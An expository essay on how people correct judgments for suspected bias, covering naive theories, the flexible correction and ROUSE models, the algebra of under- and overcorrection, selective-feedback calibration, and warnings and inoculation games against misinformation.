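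In this model, people leave information out of their impression of the target because they think something irrelevant brought it to mind, because it doesn't seem to describe the target, or because using it would break a rule of conversation, such as not repeating oneself. Only the first reason is a response to suspected bias, so contrast can arise even when people aren't trying to correct their judgment.

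Fritz Strack's model, also from 1992, is closer to Wegener and Petty's. According to Bless and Schwarz, people in both models consider how something may have influenced them and then adjust the judgment they have reached, without changing their picture of the target.

All four models allow people to shift a judgment away from a context that they expect to pull it closer. Strack and colleagues (1993), for example, had people learn trait words in one task and form an impression of a person in another. Their impressions shifted towards the words, but shifted away if the researchers had just asked them to list the words. Martin would explain the shift away by a reset that went too far, Schwarz and Bless by exclusion, and Wegener and Petty by an exaggerated belief about how much the words had influenced them, and the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

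The models make different predictions when a person expects contrast. The table gives these predictions for someone who has been thinking about Hawaii, is about to rate the weather in Indianapolis, and suspects that Hawaii is influencing her.

| Model | What she does | Her rating of Indianapolis |
|---|---|---|
| Set/reset | Removes thoughts of lovely weather from her impression | Stays the same or falls |
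| Inclusion/exclusion | Keeps Hawaii out of her picture of Indianapolis, where it never was | Stays the same or falls |
| Strack's model | Adjusts for the influence she thinks Hawaii had | Rises |
| Flexible correction | Adjusts against the contrast that her naive theory describes | Rises |

Petty and Wegener found that ratings rise. This finding counts against set/reset and inclusion/exclusion as complete accounts of correction, but it doesn't distinguish the flexible correction model from Strack's. Wegener and Petty went further by measuring people's theories of bias separately and showing that these theories predict bias in both directions.

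She could also raise her rating by dropping Hawaii from her standard of good weather, as a defender of the inclusion/exclusion model might point out. But the model's step for screening out irrelevant influences decides only what goes into the picture of the target. Bless and Schwarz don't defend the model this way. They use the same case to explain correction by naive theory, imagining someone who would give the Midwest a 3 but blames Hawaii for the low score and raises it to a 5.

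They treat the two kinds of correction as complementary. They think people are most likely to adjust a finished judgment when they notice the influence late, have no untainted information to start again from, or would find starting again too much trouble. People who notice the influence before forming a judgment are more likely to build a different picture of the target. Bless and Schwarz said in 2010 that nobody had tested this idea about timing systematically. It doesn't fit the weather experiments especially well. Vaughn and Weary's students, for instance, read their warning before they rated the Midwestern cities, and some of them still corrected upwards, though they may have formed a first impression as soon as they saw the names.

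In all four models, knowing about an influence leads people to correct for it only if they regard it as illegitimate. Bless and Schwarz point out that priming experiments make an influence's illegitimacy unusually clear, because the researchers present the priming and the judgment as unrelated studies. In conversation, however, people expect each other to build on what has just been said, so survey respondents who are well aware of the previous question don't usually try to remove its influence on their next answer.

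### Where naive theories come from

People can't get their theories by observing their own biases, since they have no access to how their impressions formed. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that when people explain what influenced them, they mostly report what would plausibly influence anyone, drawing on ideas they share with the people around them. Their evidence was that participants in an experiment often gave the same explanations as outsiders who had only heard it described, and that both groups were often wrong.

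The weather studies are consistent with this account. Vaughn and Weary asked 29 students how being in one's dream holiday spot would affect judgments of an ordinary place, on a scale from −4 (it would seem less pleasant) to 4 (more pleasant). The average answer was −2.34. The students had a firm opinion about a bias they had not just experienced, presumably because comparison is a familiar idea.

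People may invent a theory about a less familiar influence when they need one. Petty, Wegener and White give the example of annoying background noise. Nobody has a rule about whether to believe messages that come with static, so a listener who thinks the static may have affected her has to work out how it did.

A theory that is sensible in general can lead someone to correct in the wrong direction in a particular case. In the Nixon example, a voter may believe that thinking about a disgraced politician makes other politicians look worse. This would be true of her opinion of politicians as a group. If she applied the same theory to Gingrich, she would raise her opinion of him even though the comparison with Nixon had already made him look better.

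Even trivial details can change how context affects a judgment. Wänke, Bless and Schwarz (1999) showed people a bottle of wine alongside a lobster, cigarettes and a television guide. They asked some people which products were food, which grouped the wine with the lobster. They asked others which products a shop had to sell quickly, which grouped the wine with the cigarettes. The first group rated the wine more highly than the second, and people asked neither question gave ratings in between. Because everyone saw the same four products, nobody could have used a general theory about lobster or cigarettes to work out how those products had affected their judgment.

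In the doctoral dissertation *Dimensional range overlap model for explanation of contextual priming effects*, Chien proposes another hidden factor that may determine the direction of a bias. A context and a target each have a range of plausible interpretations. If the ranges overlap, the judgment should move towards the context, and if they don't, it should move away. To correct the bias, a person would have to know how wide each range was and how far apart they were, which is a lot to expect in an everyday judgment.

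The size of the correction is also hard to judge. In the inclusion/exclusion model, the effect of one piece of information shrinks as the amount and extremity of the other information grows. Someone who can think of only two other politicians will lower their opinion of politicians more because of one crooked politician than a political journalist will. The two would need different corrections for the same influence, but a naive theory about scandals is unlikely to allow for how much a person knows.

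A naive theory also may not be expressed in the units needed to make a correction. The students whose answers averaged −2.34 expected a fairly strong effect, but that doesn't establish how many points to add to a rating of Indianapolis. And people seldom find out whether their correction was right, because they never see the judgment they would otherwise have made. An employer may overcorrect for applicants' accents for an entire career without finding out.

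### Are people only following a hint?

When a researcher tells students not to let a speaker influence them, the students may conclude that the speaker has influenced them and that the researcher wants a different answer. They may then give one to be helpful, without changing their minds. If so, the experiments show how people comply with a request, but little about how they correct a judgment when nobody asks them to.

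The objection has some force against the persuasion experiments. The instruction named the speaker, and a student who knows that her feelings about an unpleasant speaker are the problem hardly needs a theory of bias to guess that the researcher expects her to judge his proposal more favorably. The objection has less force against the weather experiments, where the instruction gave no direction. A wish to please the researcher could explain why a student changed her ratings, but she would still need something like a naive theory to decide whether to raise or lower them.

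In the last of their 1993 experiments, Petty and Wegener also tested subtler cues to correct, which produced the same corrections as the explicit instruction. Vaughn and Weary asked students to make sure that their ratings reflected their true response, and to adjust if they felt that something might be having an unwanted influence. This warning did not claim that there was a bias.

The best evidence may come from a study that Wegener, Edwards, Petty and Weary ran in 1996, which Petty, Wegener and White describe from the unpublished data. In what seemed to be a separate study, participants first said how they thought white noise would affect people's reactions to a message or a speaker. They then heard a persuasive message through heavy static, and all of them received the same instruction to correct. The more a participant believed that noise makes people react badly, the more favourably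 they rated the message and the speaker. Since everyone received the same instruction, it can't explain why some people adjusted more than others. The study would be easier to rely on if the researchers had published it in full.

None of this shows that people who correct a rating have changed what they think. A student who gives the speaker's proposal a higher mark because she was told to be fair might still vote against it.

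### Later tests

Vaughn and Weary's main experiment examined who bothers to correct, a part of the model that the earlier studies had not tested. They gave 195 students the names of three tropical holiday spots and then asked them to rate the weather in Indianapolis, Kansas City and Des Moines from 1 to 9. Half first read the cautious warning. Another 49 students rated the cities without thinking about the tropics and gave them 4.86 on average. All the students also filled in a questionnaire about how often they doubt that they understand the causes of things.

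Among students who read the warning, those with more of these doubts rated the Midwestern weather higher, which is the direction of correction, but doubt made no difference among students who had no warning. The most doubtful students corrected without going too far. In the smaller study of 29 students, doubt had no detectable connection with people's naive theories, so the doubtful students probably held the same belief as the others but were more inclined to act on it. The flexible correction model would explain the result this way, though the study was too small to rule out a modest connection.

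A second experiment, with 73 students, concerned the belief that more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter. The belief is false, but words that begin with "r" are easier to think of. Students in the smaller study had recognised that words seem rarer when they are harder to recall. In the main experiment, the most doubtful students again corrected more when they had read the warning. They corrected in the right direction, but this time not far enough.

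Vaughn and Weary also tried to repeat a comparison from *The smell of bias*, which Diederik Stapel co-wrote. They varied how noticeable the holiday spots were by having some students only read the names and others rate them. This made no difference to the results, as they reported in a footnote in 2003, eight years before Stapel's fraud came to light.

These experiments support the model but are not fully independent of it, because Vaughn and Weary worked at Ohio State, where Petty also taught, used Wegener and Petty's materials, and thanked Wegener for his comments. Researchers have since applied the model in other areas. Chien used it in a dissertation on how consumers correct their opinions of products, and Wegener, Kerr and colleagues (2000) applied it to jury instructions in *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments*. Chien, Wegener and colleagues (2014) observe in *The Flexible Correction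 Model* that psychologists have studied many biases but have paid less attention to how people react to them.

Measuring people's naive theories before asking them to correct makes the model testable, because otherwise a researcher can always invent a theory afterwards to match the correction. According to *The log in my eye* (Baker, 2019), researchers had rarely done this in politics. They had studied how irrelevant political information affects people's judgments without asking people how much bias they expected in themselves. A Republican and a Democrat who receive the same warning about partisan bias may have quite different beliefs about how biased they are, and the model predicts that they will then correct by different amounts even if they are equally biased.

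## When does a correction bring a judgment closer to the truth?

People who rely on a naive theory will seldom subtract exactly the right amount, so it matters how far off a correction can be before it leaves the judgment further from the truth than no correction would. The algebra used here is the author's own, not taken from the psychological literature, and needs only school mathematics.

### How far off a correction can be

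As before, J is the judgment without the influence and b is the bias. A person who subtracts c says J + b − c, which changes their error from b to b − c. If b is positive, the correction reduces the error when

(b − c)² < b², or c(c − 2b) < 0,

which holds only if c lies between 0 and 2b.

Bias raised the woman's kindness rating from 50 to 62, so any deduction of less than 24 points brings it closer to 50. Both the undercorrection of 5 and the overcorrection of 20 therefore make the rating more accurate. Overcorrection does harm only when people take off more than twice the bias. A correction in the wrong direction always does harm, and so does any correction when there is no bias.

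These errors are distances from J, and J may be wrong. Suppose the woman habitually rates strangers 12 points too harshly and this one deserves a 62. The kind words have cancelled her harshness, and removing their influence makes her less accurate. If J is off by e, her total error is e + b, and a correction of c brings her closer to the truth only if c lies between 0 and 2(e + b).

People who share a bias also don't all subtract the same amount. If their corrections have a mean of m and a variance of s², the mean squared error after correction is (b − m)² + s². This is less than b² only if

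s² < m(2b − m).

With a bias of 12 and an average correction of 12, the corrections reduce the mean squared error only if their standard deviation s is below 12. In the earlier example of 100 warned people, half changed nothing and half subtracted 24, so s was exactly 12. The warning removed the average bias but left the mean squared error unchanged. If people subtract only 6 on average, their corrections have to vary less, with s below about 10.4.

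### When only some judgments are biased

Suppose a reviewer scores grant applications out of 100. Professional writers have polished three in ten of them, and the polish adds 10 points to her score. She knows both figures but can't tell which applications are the polished ones, so she takes the same amount off every score. If q is the share of biased scores, her mean squared error is

q(b − c)² + (1 − q)c² = qb² − 2qbc + c².

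This is smallest when c = qb, which is 3 points here. Any correction above 2qb, or 6 points, is worse than none.

| Points taken off every score | Squared error, polished | Squared error, unpolished | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 49 | 9 | 21 |
| 6 | 16 | 36 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 70 |

If she takes off the full 10 points, she more than doubles her error, even though the bias is exactly 10 points. A full correction helps only if more than half the scores are biased. So knowing the direction and size of a bias, which is Wilson and Brekke's third condition, is not enough for someone who can't tell which judgments it has affected.

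Even the 3-point correction helps only if errors are squared, which makes large errors count for more. The correction makes seven scores in ten slightly wrong and the other three less wrong. It raises the average size of the errors from 3 points to 4.2, so if the reviewer cares about that average instead, she should leave the scores alone.

### Discrimination and response bias

She could instead deduct points only from applications that look polished to her. How well this works depends on her *discrimination*, her ability to tell polished applications from unpolished ones, and not on her *response bias*, her general readiness to call an application polished. In signal detection theory, as Huber (2000) explains in *Perception and Preference in Short-term Word Priming*, each case gives a person some amount of evidence. Discrimination is better when the evidence from the two kinds of case overlaps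 less, while response bias is set by how much evidence the person requires before choosing one kind over the other.

A warning can change how readily a reviewer suspects an application without improving her ability to tell polished applications from the others. Suppose she at first suspects 40% of the polished applications and 20% of the others, and then 80% and 60% after a warning about professional writers. If there are equal numbers of both kinds, she classifies 60% of them correctly both before and after the warning. The usual measure of discrimination, d′, doesn't change either. It converts both rates into positions on a bell curve and takes the difference, which is −0.25 − (−0.84) = 0.59 before the warning and 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 after it. An observer who counted only the polished applications she caught would wrongly conclude that the warning had doubled her skill.

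When only three applications in ten are polished, the warning makes her less accurate, because most of the new suspicions fall on unpolished work. She classifies 68% correctly before it and 52% afterwards. Her scores suffer as well. If she takes 10 points off every application she suspects, her mean squared error is 32 before the warning and 48 after it, compared with 30 if she never corrects at all. Full deductions reduce the error only if

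h/f > (1 − q)/q,

where h is the share of biased cases she suspects and f the share of unbiased ones. With q at 0.3, she would have to suspect polished applications at more than 2.33 times the rate of unpolished ones. Before the warning the ratio is 2, and after it 1.33.

She would do better to deduct points in proportion to the chance that a score is biased. Before the warning, 46% of the applications she suspects are polished, and so are 24% of those she doesn't suspect. Deducting 4.6 points from the first group and 2.4 from the second lowers her mean squared error to about 20. This is barely better than deducting 3 points from every score, because her suspicions are such a weak guide to which applications are polished.

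### The ROUSE model

Huber's thesis applies the same principle to word recognition: the more likely evidence is to be contaminated, the less it should be trusted. He published the model a year later with Richard Shiffrin, Keith Lyle and Kirsten Ruys in an article of the same title (2001). They called it ROUSE, for "responding optimally with unknown sources of evidence".

In their experiments, a target word flashes on a screen for about a twentieth of a second, and then a pattern covers it. The participant then picks which of two words flashed. Shortly before the flash, the screen shows two words called primes, and sometimes one of them is also one of the choices. Suppose the choices are TOWN and SEAM, and the participant has glimpsed a T. If neither prime began with a T, the glimpse is good evidence for TOWN. If one of them did, the T may be left over from the prime.

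In the model, each word is a set of 20 features that can be active or inactive. The flash activates each feature of the target with probability β, a prime activates each feature it shares with a choice with probability α, and visual noise activates any feature with probability γ. The participant knows which features are active and which of them the primes contained, but not what activated them. Each feature's likelihood ratio is the probability of its state if its word was the target, divided by the probability of that state if the word wasn't.

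| State of the feature | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Inactive, in a prime or not | 1 − β |
| Active, not in a prime | [1 − (1 − β)(1 − γ)] / γ |
| Active, in a prime | [1 − (1 − α′)(1 − β)(1 − γ)] / [1 − (1 − α′)(1 − γ)] |

The participant's estimate of α, written α′, may be wrong. If α′ is 0, an active feature from a prime counts as much as any other active feature. As α′ approaches 1, the feature's ratio approaches 1 and the feature stops counting as evidence. The participant multiplies the ratios for each word and picks the word with the larger product.

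Huber illustrates the model with β = 0.05, γ = 0.02 and α = 0.1. An inactive feature then has a ratio of 0.95, and an active feature that was in neither prime has a ratio of 3.45. Suppose TOWN was a prime, SEAM wasn't, and SEAM has one active feature. The table gives the odds that TOWN was the target if TOWN has three or four active features. Odds above 1 favour TOWN.

| Estimate α′ | Ratio for an active feature in a prime | Odds, three active | Odds, four active |
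|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no discounting) | 3.45 | 13.2 | 47.9 |
| 0.05 (too low) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 2.66 |
| 0.10 (correct) | 1.37 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| 0.30 (too high) | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

When three features are active, someone with the correct estimate narrowly prefers SEAM, and someone whose estimate is too low wrongly prefers TOWN. When four are active, someone with the correct estimate narrowly prefers TOWN, but someone whose estimate is too high still picks SEAM.

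### Discounting too little and too much

In the first experiment, 55 students saw the primes for half a second and took them to be only a signal to get ready. Another 52 spent about three seconds deciding whether the two primes were both living or both non-living things. A repeated word was as likely to be the wrong answer as the right one. The table shows how often the students chose correctly.

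| Words that had appeared as primes | Students who only saw the primes | Students who had to think about them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither choice | 69% | 76% |
| Both choices | 63% | 65% |
| The right answer only | 77% | 72% |
| The wrong answer only | 57% | 78% |

The students who only saw the primes leaned towards repeated words, and those who had to think about them leaned away. The model fits best if the first group discounted too little (a true α of 0.073 and an estimate of 0.054) and the second too much (a true α of 0.085 and an estimate of 0.152). The evidence that the first group discounted too little is considerably stronger. In a second experiment, the students who had to think about the primes again did worse when the right answer was the repeated word (72% correct, against 77% when it was not), but this difference could have been chance.

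Even a perfect estimate of α wouldn't have made the students as accurate as they were without repeated words. When both choices had been primes, neither had an advantage on average, yet accuracy fell in both groups. Huber explains that the primes activate a few more features of one word on some trials and of the other word on others. Discounting removes the average effect of the primes, but it can't remove this random variation, and in the model accuracy falls by the same amount whatever the value of α′.

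Huber chose the estimates to fit the students' answers, so a good fit is not independent evidence that people misjudge the strength of a prime. In *Mechanisms of Source Confusion and Discounting in Short-Term Priming 2*, Huber, Shiffrin and colleagues (2002) tested the model more strictly by deriving predictions in advance. In the model, an active feature always counts at least slightly in favour of its word, even if it was in a prime. People can therefore lean away from a repeated word only by discounting real evidence from the flash along with the contamination. If the flash is too short to provide any evidence, people who have thought about the primes should go back to preferring repeated words. They did, and the same thing happened when the primes only slightly resembled the choices, as the model had also predicted.

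This kind of discounting is probably not deliberate, and so not a correction in the strict sense. Weidemann, Huber and Shiffrin (2005), in *Confusion and Compensation in Visual Perception*, found that people leaned away from a prime they had seen for a long time, but towards it if it then appeared again briefly. It is hard to see why anyone would choose that strategy. The experiments still show that even a system built to discount contaminated evidence will err in either direction if its estimate of the contamination's strength is wrong.

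Wagenmakers, Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest in *REMI and ROUSE* that the model may explain some results outside word recognition. Murphy and Zajonc had people rate how much they liked Chinese characters, each shown after a pleasant or unpleasant prime. Very brief primes shifted the ratings in the direction of the prime, while longer ones had no effect or a slight opposite effect. Wagenmakers and colleagues propose that people don't discount a prime they can't identify and may discount a visible one too much. This explanation fits Wilson and Brekke's condition of awareness, but it was proposed after the results were known.

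### How anyone learns the size of a bias

Immediate feedback on every judgment, which few people ever get, can teach people which way to adjust without removing their bias. Weidemann, Huber and Shiffrin (2008), in *Prime Diagnosticity in Short-Term Repetition Priming*, told 84 students after every choice whether they had been right. In different parts of the experiment, a repeated word was three times as likely to be right as wrong, three times as likely to be wrong as right, or equally likely to be either. The students picked this up within 60 trials and chose repeated words more often when these were usually right. But they still favoured words they had seen for a twentieth of a second over words they had seen for a full second, and they adapted much less when the odds changed later.

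People often learn how a case turned out only if they acted on it. In *Naive calibration*, Antler and Bachi (2026) work out mathematically how this affects someone trying to learn the size of a bias. In their main example, an entrepreneur has an estimate of what each project will earn. She calculates how much past estimates exceeded actual earnings on average, and subtracts that amount from each new estimate. Planners use a similar method for large construction projects, where estimates tend to be too optimistic. However, the entrepreneur's records cover only the projects she carried out.

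Suppose each project costs 40 and earns anything from 0 to 100, and that half the estimates are exactly right while the other half are random numbers from the same range. Across all projects, the estimates are correct on average. If the entrepreneur trusts them, she accepts every project with an estimate of at least 40. The accepted projects have an average estimate of 70 but earn 60 on average, because a random number is more likely to get a project accepted if it is high. She concludes that estimates are 10 too high on average.

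She now subtracts 10, which means that she accepts only projects with estimates of at least 50. These have an average estimate of 75 and earn 62.5, so the bias seems to have grown to 12.5. If she recalculates it from each new batch of projects, it settles at 13.3. Antler and Bachi's general formula for this value is

b* = K(1 − p)/(1 + p),

where K is the cost of a project and p is the share of estimates that are exactly right.

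By then she turns down every project with an estimate below 53.3. Someone who knew how estimates and earnings were related would accept any project with an estimate above 30, since an estimate of 30 is on average 10 too low. Nearly a quarter of all projects fall between these two limits. They would have been profitable on average, but she never carries them out, so her records contain no evidence that her limit is too high.

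Even with data on every project, she would still be too strict, because she would find no average bias and accept only estimates of 40 or more. The estimates are too high at the top of the range and too low at the bottom, but she, like the grant reviewer, is applying one correction to cases that need different ones.

Antler and Bachi prove that in a wide class of such situations, the bias people perceive is never smaller than the real average bias, and that more experience doesn't remove the error. Subtracting too much can still be better than subtracting nothing. In another of their examples, the entrepreneur should accept projects with estimates above 2. She would accept anything above 1 if she trusted the estimates, and her flawed correction raises that threshold to about 2.34. The correction is too large, but it increases her profits because the projects it rules out would have lost money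 on average.

The direction of the error depends on what people record. Antler and Bachi contrast their result with an earlier model by Philippe Jehiel, in which the entrepreneur knows what past projects earned but not the estimates that led to their acceptance. She has to make new estimates of those projects to compare them with a new one, and she ends up too optimistic. Both results are theoretical, though Antler and Bachi cite experiments in which people treated selected data as if it were complete.

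They expect the same excessive caution from a doctor who sees diagnostic test results only for patients she referred, and from a loan officer who learns only whether the people he lent to repaid their loans. Similarly, a law firm that compares interview scores with later performance would have records only for the people it hired, most of whom did well at interview. Its partners might conclude that interviews make candidates look better than they are, and lower everyone's scores.

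## How often do warned people correct too much?

Nobody can give a general rate, because experimenters mostly report group averages, in which individual errors can cancel out, and tend to study one influence at a time. In some experiments, people overcorrected after a reminder of words they had heard, after learning that a piece of evidence was irrelevant, or after a warning about false information. In other experiments, some of them quite similar, people corrected too little.

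### Reminding people of a prime

Reminding people of trait words they heard earlier can reverse the words' effect, as Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) found in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*. Their students listened to ten tones, marked each as high or low, and wrote down the word that came before it. Four of the words were traits, meaning roughly "friendly" or "helpful" for some students and "dishonourable" for the rest. After searching a list for numbers divisible by seven, half the students answered four questions about the tones, such as how many of the words had been adjectives. These questions served as the reminder, but did not suggest that the words might influence anyone.

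Everyone then heard about Thomas, a student assistant with access to the faculty's desks. His friend had failed an exam and was afraid of failing again, so Thomas gave him some of the questions. The students could see this as helpful or dishonest. The table shows their average ratings of Thomas on nine-point scales, where higher is more favourable.

| Rating and condition | After "friendly" words | After "dishonourable" words |
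|---|---|---|
| Likable, no reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Likable, reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 |
| Helpful rather than dishonest, no reminder | 6.15 | 4.60 |
| Helpful rather than dishonest, reminder | 5.65 | 6.91 |

No group heard only neutral words, so the unbiased rating is unknown. But if the unbiased likability rating lay between 4.95 and 6.10, the averages of the two groups without a reminder, the reminder must have left at least one group further from it. Among students who had heard "dishonourable" words, the reminder raised the average by 2 points, which moved it further from the unbiased rating unless that rating was above 5.95. Among those who had heard "friendly" words, the reminder lowered the average by half a point, which moved it further away if the unbiased rating was above 5.85.

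Strack and colleagues state this reversal as their hypothesis when they present the results, but write in the discussion that they had not predicted it. It is also unclear whether the students were correcting deliberately. Only two of the 83 mentioned the influence under study when questioned afterwards, and only after specific prompting. The researchers left these two out of the analysis. If the other students were correcting for the words, they were unaware of it or didn't report it.

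The groups had only 20 or 21 students each. I estimate from the published statistics that two groups had to differ by about 1.1 points in likability for the difference to be statistically significant. The observed differences were 1.15 and 1.35. Small experiments with barely significant results tend to overestimate the effect they report.

The assimilation half of the result is doubtful too, given the replication record. In Srull and Wyer's 1979 experiment, people unscrambled sentences and then rated the hostility of an ambiguous character called Donald on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points higher than those who had unscrambled few hostile ones. McCarthy and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 and found a difference of 0.08 points in their main analysis, which covered 22 laboratories and more than 5,000 people.

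McCarthy and colleagues did not test reminders, so people may still shift away from words they have been reminded of. But if trait words hardly affect judgments, the students who heard about Thomas had almost nothing to correct. Their reversal, if real, would be an unnecessary correction rather than an overcorrection.

### Having attention to spare

In *Context Effects at Encoding and Judgment in Consumption Settings*, Meyers-Levy and Tybout (1997) tested when people have enough attention to correct their judgments. They started from the set/reset model, in which people who remove an influence tend to remove too much.

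In their first experiment, 81 students read either cheerful or gloomy statements and described the feelings of the people who had supposedly written them. Then, in what seemed to be a separate study, they read about a new drink, tasted it and rated it. The description fit a soft drink. Half the students read that it was a soft drink, and the other half read that it was a fruit juice, which made the product harder to classify. A second experiment, with 77 women, used news stories to set the mood. Some of the women read that 90% of people surveyed considered the drink a fruit juice, and others read that opinion was evenly split.

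The table gives the average ratings, out of 7, from participants who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking.

| Experiment and product | After cheerful material | After gloomy material |
|---|---|---|
| First, easy to classify | 3.86 | 5.17 |
| First, hard to classify | 5.27 | 2.88 |
| Second, easy to classify | 4.10 | 5.23 |
| Second, hard to classify | 4.90 | 2.43 |

After cheerful material, people liked the drink more when it was hard to classify and less when it was easy to classify. Meyers-Levy and Tybout conclude that everyone wanted to discount their mood, but only those with attention to spare could do so, and they discounted it too much. People who got less enjoyment from thinking showed no such effects in their overall opinion of the drink, but in the second experiment their ratings of specific features, such as how healthy it was, followed the same pattern.

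This explanation rests on limited evidence. Nobody warned the participants or asked whether they thought their mood had affected them, so the reversal itself is the only sign that they corrected. Each group had about ten people, and the reversal in the second experiment narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Mood also had no detectable effect until people had tasted the drink. Meyers-Levy and Tybout suggest that people had been holding back their opinions until then. In their follow-up, where nobody expected a taste, the pattern did appear, although the reversal again fell just short of significance.

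Meyers-Levy and Tybout describe an earlier experiment by Meyers-Levy and Sternthal, which shows that paying attention isn't enough to make people correct for an influence that seems legitimate. People read an advertisement for a new restaurant that mentioned what had previously occupied the site. If it had been another restaurant, everyone rated the new one higher when the old one had been good. If it had been a clothes shop, people who thought carefully rated the new restaurant higher when the shop had been worse. Presumably people considered the previous business relevant only if it was a restaurant.

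### When evidence turns out to be irrelevant

People can also overcorrect when they learn that a piece of evidence should not count. *Overcorrection* (2004), a legal article from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes a study of two job candidates. One had two positive letters of recommendation, and the other had two positive letters and a negative one that later turned out to be irrelevant. The remaining evidence was the same for both, but participants thought the second candidate was better.

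The article treats this as an example of a systematic tendency in which people who add a piece of information and then subtract it don't return to where they started. According to Strack and colleagues, Hatvany and Strack (1980) similarly found that mock jurors who learned that incriminating evidence was invalid thought the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen it.

These results could have causes other than a misjudged subtraction. Participants may sympathize with a candidate whose file contains a damaging letter by mistake, or with a defendant facing worthless evidence. If they raise a rating out of sympathy, they aren't trying to recover an unbiased judgment, so the increase would not strictly be an overcorrection. Participants might also compare the two good letters with the bad one, which would make the good ones look better.

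In other studies, people go on relying on a false claim after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) tested whether warnings prevent it. A general warning did little. A specific warning, which explained that misinformation can go on influencing people after a correction, worked better but did not eliminate the effect. In a further experiment, combining the specific warning with another explanation of the events reduced the effect more, but still did not eliminate it.

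So a withdrawn letter can help a candidate, while a withdrawn claim continues to mislead readers. One likely reason is that an employer who disregards the letter still has two other considerations to go on, whereas a reader who gives up a false claim about what caused an accident may be left with no explanation. Giving readers an alternative explanation reduced the effect, which fits this account, but if the account is right, the effect should have disappeared, and it didn't.

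### Warnings that taint true information

If a warning covers a whole source, people may correct unnecessarily by rejecting true information along with the false. Echterhoff, Groll and Hirst named this the *tainted truth effect* in 2007. In their research, people witnessed an event, read a description of it, and then learned that the description contained errors. Warned people were less likely to recognise details of the event that the description had reported accurately, especially minor or hard-to-remember ones.

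An online experiment in April 2017 tested the effect with political news. The 434 American participants watched a four-minute video of three short speeches in Congress and later read a news article about them. One group read an entirely accurate article, another read one in which 11 of the 20 details the researchers planned to test were false, and a third read a vague summary. Half the people in each group then saw a warning that some information in the article was inaccurate. The memory test asked what the speakers had said in the video.

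People who had read the vague summary remembered about 59% of the details. False details in the article reduced this to 46% for the facts they concerned, and the warning raised it to 52%, recovering a little under half of the loss. The warning also reduced how often people chose the false version from 33% to 25%, but people who had never read that version chose it only 18% of the time. The warned people plainly undercorrected, which agrees with a review of 25 studies by Blank and Launay (2014), in which warnings after the event removed about half the effect of misinformation on average.

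The same warning also lowered scores somewhat when the whole article was accurate. Unwarned people scored between 72% and 76%, while warned people scored a few points lower and chose "none of the answers are correct" about twice as often. Warned people still did better than those who had read only the vague summary, so the warning did not cancel the benefit of reading an accurate article. The researchers tested this tainted truth effect in three ways, and only one difference, a fall of about 8 points, was statistically significant.

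A single warning can therefore cause both undercorrection and unnecessary correction. In the partly false article, the warning improved memory for the false details by about 6 points and worsened it for the true ones by about 4. If these figures are right, warned readers remember more overall only when at least 42% of the details are false. That threshold is very rough, since both figures could be due to chance, but most articles contain far fewer errors. Readers who learn only that "some" of an article is wrong are like the grant reviewer who takes the same number of points off every application.

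### Training people to spot misinformation

The largest body of evidence on this problem concerns games that teach people how misinformation works. In Bad News, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player builds a following by spreading false stories and learns six techniques, such as impersonating people and inventing conspiracies. Go Viral! is a five-minute version about COVID-19. Psychologists call this approach *inoculation* because, like a vaccine, it exposes people to a weakened dose of misinformation before they meet the real thing.

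Players typically trust false headlines less after the game. They may have learned to recognise false headlines (discrimination), or they may trust all headlines less (response bias). *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier papers to separate the two.

They measured discrimination by the area under a curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a person will rate a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. For response bias they used

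B″ = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF],

where H is the share of true headlines that a person calls true and F is the share of false headlines that they call true. B″ is 0 if the person is equally likely to make a mistake about either kind, and it rises towards 1 as they call more headlines false. The table gives some of the results.

| Game and group | People | AUC before | AUC after | B″ before | B″ after |
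|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, players who opted into a survey | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, controlled experiment | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Comparison group, same experiment | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Go Viral!, controlled experiment | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Comparison group, same experiment | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The games changed response bias far more than discrimination. Even where discrimination improved, the game may not have been the cause. In the Go Viral! experiment, the comparison group improved almost as much. In the large Bad News survey, the researchers wrote the false headlines themselves and took the true ones from major news events, so many players would already have known the true ones.

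Higham and colleagues argued in 2024 that comparing the average ratings of true and false headlines, as earlier researchers had often done, can mislead too. Suppose someone gives every true headline a 6 and every false one a 4. After a game she becomes stricter, and gives the true ones a 5 and the false ones a 2. The gap has grown from 2 points to 3, which suggests that she got better at telling them apart, but she could already do so perfectly before the game.

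In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria repeated one of the original Bad News experiments with 353 people. Only three of the original's 21 tweets were true, so the teams used 32 tweets, eight of them true. After the game, players' belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true tweets by 0.51, but their ability to tell the two apart did not change.

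One study from India had found that people became markedly better at discriminating between true and fake headlines, but everyone in it saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the later set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants and switched the two sets for half of them. Discrimination did not improve significantly. Participants did not become stricter overall either, though those who saw the headlines in the original order did.

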